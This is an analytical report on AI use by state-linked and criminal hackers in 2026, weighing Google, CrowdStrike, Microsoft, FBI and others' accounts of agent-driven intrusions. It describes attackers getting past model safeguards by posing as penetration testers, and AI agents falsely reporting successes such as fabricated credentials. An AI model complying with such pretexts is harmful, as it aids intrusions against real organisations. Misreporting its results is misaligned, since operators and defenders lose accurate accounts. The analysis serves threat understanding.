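The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", covers activity that Google tracked in the second quarter. Its main case was again not Chinese. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant traced the theft of thousands of credentials to a suspected criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker set up AI agents there that searched for credentials and fixed their own technical problems. ITPro reports that planning, building and carrying out the campaign took less than six hours.

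A Chinese espionage group had much less success with automation. It used Gemini to design a framework that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion by itself, but the group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. According to SiliconANGLE, Google concluded that attackers were handing more decisions to models but that nobody had yet deployed a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets.

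Other Chinese groups used AI more widely, but mostly in ways similar to those in the January 2025 report. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes how a group called Basin Castle used language models to profile important targets, write and translate phishing lures, develop malware and fix commands that failed after a break-in. Ravine Castle, also known as APT24, used Gemini throughout its operations. It also used the model to produce political propaganda and research how to pass leaked data anonymously to journalists and influencers.

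Google suspects the China-nexus espionage group UNC6508 of a newer tactic, installing open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, explains that the victim then pays for the computing power and no AI company sees the requests, so detection depends much more on the victim's own security. The group could also have avoided an AI company's attention by running the models on its own servers, so the free computing power may have been the bigger attraction. Neither Ticong nor SiliconANGLE reports which tasks the hackers gave the models, which makes it hard to judge how much the models helped them.

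UNC6508 was a capable group well before this. Its campaign against North American universities, medical centres and military research institutions went back to 2023. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) reports that the group sought information on subjects such as defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific. The hackers repeatedly targeted servers running REDCap, which researchers use to manage study data. In one case they installed malware that collected passwords and survived software upgrades. They later took over an administrator's account and secretly forwarded selected emails to themselves. Some of these intrusions went undetected for more than a year, according to Ticong.

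That stealth came from custom malware, stolen credentials and traffic routed through American servers, and the published accounts of the earlier campaign do not attribute it to AI. Mandiant's other work on Chinese groups fits this pattern. In September 2025 it reported that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor it linked to China-nexus groups, had stayed undetected for 393 days on average, largely by hiding on equipment that can't run ordinary security software. The median across all of Mandiant's investigations in 2024 was 11 days, and the gap is far too large to be explained by the difference between an average and a median. The clearest benefits of AI in Google's reports are speed and breadth of knowledge, which matter less to a spy willing to wait a year. AI agents that probe a network quickly might make such a spy easier to notice.

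### What the logs miss

Usage logs record what a hacker asked and how the model replied, but not what the hacker did with the reply. Gemini refused UNC795's attempts to create prohibited capabilities, for instance, yet the group kept using it several days a week. The group presumably found the model useful for something, but the logs can't show whether it improved the group's intrusions. Mandiant's investigators could fill this gap when they find code or commands that match a request. So far, Google has published few such matches for Chinese groups.

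Google's reports also consist mostly of case studies rather than counts, so they can't show how much Chinese use of AI has grown, or how much of the apparent growth comes from Google getting better at spotting it. In February, Google said that over the previous quarter it had come to better understand how requests to Gemini turned into real operations. That improvement makes the later reports harder to compare with the earlier ones. CrowdStrike's growth figures have the same problem.

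Some use of Gemini must also go unattributed. The May report describes a trade in anonymised access to commercial models, in which intermediaries hide the user's identity and software registers new accounts automatically. Google can still see the requests, but it may not be able to tell that they come from a Chinese group.

Google and Mandiant see even less of what hackers do with open-weight models they run privately. Google has no logs of this use, and Mandiant sees only what reaches the victim. These models are good enough to be worth using. An independent evaluation cited by Lawfare found that China's Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, was competitive with recent American models on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Newer Kimi models have since replaced it. If TeamT5 is right that Chinese groups now mostly use open-weight models, Google's Gemini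 cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and to punish.

Hackers have good reason to avoid a model whose owner also investigates them, at least for their most sensitive work, so the Chinese use that Google detects is probably the less careful use. This weakens Google's reassuring findings more than its alarming ones. Its statement in February 2026 that it had seen no breakthrough was weak evidence about groups it couldn't watch. Google also has evidence from outside Gemini. It caught the AI-developed zero-day even though it believed the criminals had used another company's model, and it found signs of UNC6508's models in its victims' clouds. Running a model on a victim's machines hides the requests from AI companies,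 but investigators can find traces of it, such as unexplained use of graphics processors.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told SiliconANGLE that the working assumption is now that every threat actor uses AI in some capacity and benefits from it. This is very likely true of large Chinese groups, because the tools are cheap and common. But it is still an assumption, and the use could be anything from translating an email to running an intrusion.

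The September assessment of autonomy stood for about ten weeks. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using agent frameworks. On 16 November Google published a new edition of its tracker, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), with an accompanying post titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one framework exploited flaws without human input. Those flaws already had patches, so the case shows autonomy but not the ability to find zero-days.

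Google has commercial reasons both to play down and to play up how much AI helps hackers. It develops Gemini, so it benefits if people believe that hackers get little from the model beyond ordinary productivity. But it also sells security products, which customers are more likely to buy if they believe that attacks have become too fast for human defenders, and the November post promotes a defence product that uses Gemini. The change of verdict is not necessarily a sales tactic, since agents did improve quickly during 2026. However, the announcement concerns attackers in general and is not in itself evidence that Chinese groups have reached the same level of autonomy.

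## What did the AI agent campaigns of 2026 show?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) made the idea that Chinese state hackers might hand most of an intrusion to AI agents widely known. Anthropic had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company testing defences. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

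That percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and it is hard to interpret because it depends on what is counted. An agent that scans thousands of addresses carries out most of the steps in an operation while making few of the decisions. Anthropic acknowledged that only a few of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude's output sometimes included made-up results, such as credentials that did not work. Outside researchers complained that the company had released no technical indicators they could use to check its account. These doubts are mostly about how well the agents performed, rather than whether the hackers used them.

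### VAPOR PANDA and ARTEX

CrowdStrike's annual reports had not named any PANDA as a user of AI. On 29 October, the company's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described one that had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. The activity began on 17 October, and CrowdStrike's account covers 11 days of it. All of it came from one controller, the server from which the operator ran the agents.

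The agents ran on ARTEX, a framework for penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 had published it in July. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect one. VAPOR PANDA mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes how a human operator and AI agents divided the work. The operator picked the targets and set the goals. A main agent passed tasks to planning and working agents, which stored what they learned in a shared graph so that each could build on the others' findings. When one route into a network failed, the agents tried another. The operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese, such as to extract administrators' passwords. *ARTEX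 at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon software at a pharmaceutical company. This would be level 4 of 5 on Recorded Future's scale for AI malware.

CrowdStrike could see all this because the hackers were careless. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the controller intermittently exposed the group's tools, its target files and transcripts of the agents' work. Transcripts are much better evidence of AI use than Falcon's telemetry. They can also cover machines that don't run Falcon, and the operator preferred those.

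The link to China is fairly strong. CrowdStrike has tracked VAPOR PANDA since 2021, and The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) notes that the group overlaps with one that Trend Micro calls Earth Estries. The operator's instructions carried timestamps in China Standard Time, and the choice of foreign ministries as targets suggests espionage rather than crime. But in early November, Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from any government or victim, and the published evidence doesn't point to a particular Chinese agency.

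### How many break-ins, and how fast?

CrowdStrike has given two very different measures of the campaign's success. In its report, it confirmed activity after entry at nine organisations, where the hackers installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY. It also saw them trying passwords or scanning for credentials at 12 or more others. Together these are about a tenth of the targets. But CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop, with moderate confidence, that about 70% of the targets, or some 140 organisations, were confirmed or probably compromised. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports that figure, but its full headline states without qualification that the group compromised 140 targets.

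Both measures could be right, because getting into a network and doing something there are different stages of an intrusion. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that it now takes very little to exploit many targets and leave a web shell (a file on a web server that lets a hacker return later). At most of the 140 organisations, the agents may have got only that far. The 140 may also be too high if some of the evidence comes from the agents' own transcripts, since agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, as Claude did in Anthropic's case. CrowdStrike hasn't said how many of the 140 it has confirmed, so nine is a safe minimum and 140 is much less certain. Even nine is serious for 11 days' work, since the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

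Meyers also compared the agents' pace with that of human hackers, who over the past 15 years typically entered up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX the number could exceed 1,500, about 37 times as many. It is unclear whether the 1,500 commands were aimed at one victim or at all of them. Spread evenly over 200 targets, they would come to 7.5 an hour each, slower than a person. Kapko also reports that requests came as often as every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, so the larger number probably combines several agents working in parallel. Agents can also try commands that a person would tend to skip as unlikely to work, so the hackers' progress must have sped up by much less than 37 times.

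As another measure of scale, CrowdStrike reports that the planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion input tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) in a single intrusion. This is less astonishing than it sounds, because agents generally reread their instructions and notes at every step, so the same text is counted many times. If the planners read 100,000 tokens at each step, 1.4 billion tokens would amount to 14,000 steps, which is still a lot of planning for one victim.

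Kapko reports that CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks in which hackers used AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Two months are too few to establish a trend, though this 2.8-fold rise is the figure most likely to be quoted as one. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of the attackers were Chinese. ARTEX also became notorious in early October, which probably made such attacks easier to recognise.

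It also isn't clear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. If it counted each compromised organisation separately, the 140 that VAPOR PANDA compromised would exceed the October total for all attackers. CrowdStrike must therefore be either counting something larger, such as campaigns, or leaving out most of the 140. The new count does seem a better measure than the 89% rise CrowdStrike reported in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025, because it appears to cover only attacks in which agents took part.

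### Which campaigns lead back to the Chinese state?

Eight days before CrowdStrike's report, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described a separate campaign by a group it calls Storm-0940. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the hackers stole credentials for a backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT management company, and used them to get at its customers' cloud accounts. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Microsoft found that most of the targeting failed. That makes CrowdStrike's 70% look high, although the groups used different methods and the companies may define success differently.

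Sources differ on whether the ConnectWise hackers got into more than 2,250 customer accounts or only tried to. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, the compromise "enabled access" to the accounts. A reprint of the alert, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The weaker version is closer to Microsoft's own wording. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that the hackers could "reach" that many accounts at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. That rate doesn't require AI, since ordinary scripts can also try logins very quickly.

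Microsoft says Storm-0940 is aligned with the Chinese government and has been active since 2021, but it uses the name "Storm" for groups it hasn't yet fully identified. It tied the group to the ConnectWise attack because ConnectWise had published internet addresses that Microsoft had also found in its own investigations. Hackers can share or rent servers, so the match is weaker evidence than transcripts of an operator giving orders.

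The use of ARTEX is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), CrowdStrike declined to attribute a campaign that used the tool. The FBI describes those attacks as financially motivated and says the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people.

The BLOODALCHEMY backdoor is also little help in identifying the attackers. The Hacker News connects it with SilkParasite, an espionage campaign that the security company Bitdefender reported in August. Chinese groups often share malware, so the connection is weak evidence that the same people ran both campaigns, and it doesn't show that SilkParasite used agents.

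Several other firms have reported operators who speak Chinese, which is a much weaker claim than a link to the state. Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Zorz reports that Kaspersky inferred the operators' origin from Chinese comments in the code, use of a Chinese online service and server restarts that mostly fell in business hours. Kaspersky did not connect the campaign to any known group, and an ordinary criminal in China could have left the same traces.

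Hunt.io, which searches the internet for hackers' servers, comes closer to suggesting a state link in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). In June 2026 the operators broke into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and attacked two companies in Taiwan. Hunt.io considers the targets, the notes in Simplified Chinese and the servers in Hong Kong consistent with activity based in China, but it doesn't name a group. Claude Code ran the commands and kept the sessions going, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did the reasoning. Because the operators had apparently connected Anthropic's Claude Code software to DeepSeek, Anthropic may have seen little of what they asked.

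A second Hunt.io investigation, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), shows why a Chinese-speaking hacker need not be working for the state. The operator targeted Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, as a Chinese spy might. But the most extensive break-in was at a district government in Beijing, where the operator took staff account records and documents about patients. A state agency would have little reason to steal those records, though a contractor working privately might.

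Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, doesn't claim that a state was involved in its case. It describes a lone operator in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai who attacked targets opportunistically, many of them in China. The operator's most persistent manual campaign was against a government body in Malaysia, which is suggestive but isn't evidence that the operator was working for anyone.

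VAPOR PANDA is the only one of these campaigns with both a well-established China-nexus group and direct evidence of how it used agents. Storm-0940 comes closest among the others. The remaining campaigns show what Chinese-speaking hackers can do with agents, but not what the Chinese state is doing with them.

Most of this evidence also comes from operators' carelessness. CrowdStrike, Hunt.io and Unit 42 all relied on servers that the operators had left open. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself exposed target lists, session logs and the operator's passwords for AI services by starting a file server in the operator's home directory. Agents record much of what they do, so one such mistake can reveal a whole campaign. Some of the apparent surge in agent attacks in 2026 may come from this new source of evidence, and groups that secure their servers remain hard to see.

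The FBI's alert gives the firms' warnings official backing but little independent confirmation. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) notes that most of the case details come from companies, including CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The FBI attributes the abuse of ARTEX to a variety of hackers and says they mostly use DeepSeek's models because these are cheap, capable and apparently comply when the user describes the work as penetration testing. A preference for DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence of a hacker's nationality.

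Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition remained available. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. YAC News reports that one copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. If anyone uses that backdoor, investigators may find it harder to tell who was directing the agents.

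### Faster or more skilled?

Meyers told CyberScoop that these attacks didn't involve anything new and that the difference was "speed and scale". One of VAPOR PANDA's intrusions, against a Greek government body, supports this. Someone had done the hardest part years earlier by obtaining the body's authentication keys. The operator gave an agent a file from 2022 containing those keys, which the victim had probably never changed. The agent used them to read mailboxes, where it found settings for remote access. It then reached the internal network using another key, which the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024.

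The agents showed some competence. They chose their next steps, recovered from failures and in one case worked their way up to an administrator's account at a pharmaceutical company. An experienced hacker could do all of this, but not in many networks at once, so staff time was probably the main limit for a group that already had the skills. CrowdStrike's interpretation is that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets without changing its basic mission.

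In Kaspersky's case, the agent sped up the intrusion only once the operators had installed its implant. They had broken in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then done nothing for two weeks. That was the longest delay, and a faster agent wouldn't have shortened it. Once installed, the agent took two minutes to secure its access and survey the machine, and about five hours to map the network. A few days later, it needed less than an hour to spread to other machines, collect credentials and export a database.

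The FBI goes further than Meyers and says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. The Chinese cases don't show this. VAPOR PANDA had at least five years of experience, and the operator Unit 42 studied, a self-described security researcher, did better without the agent. In a May session, the operator's DeepSeek agent looked for vulnerable servers, abandoned one flaw as unpromising and chose another by itself. It failed to break into any servers because they required a login or lacked the settings that the exploits needed. Working by hand, the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, which is plausible. Agents have also improved since May, but quickly recognising that an exploit can't work on a particular target takes skill too.

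Agents can also waste their speed by pursuing a false result. In Hunt.io's second case, one AI worker wrongly reported that an attack had succeeded, and other workers kept receiving tasks based on that claim even after more than 27 follow-up tests had failed. A human team could make the same mistake, but would probably have caught it sooner because the claim was so easy to check.

Using agents also makes a hacking group easier to detect. The FBI describes ARTEX traffic as noisy and likely to trigger alerts, though it warns that an attack may be over before defenders can respond. CrowdStrike published its account of VAPOR PANDA less than two weeks after the agents started work. WARP PANDA, by contrast, stayed in one network for 22 months. A group that wants such long-term access would have to slow its agents down and give up much of their advantage.

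The best evidence against Meyers's view comes from a case with no known link to China. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which helps organisations fix security flaws, said that ARTEX was behind a September attack on the institute's own network. Bot Mutiny reports that the attacker used two zero-days to go from first entry to full control of a system in 12 minutes, and that the institute attributed the attack to an agent acting autonomously. The public accounts don't show whether the agent found the zero-days itself, which few human hackers can do, or was given them, which would make the case another example of speed.
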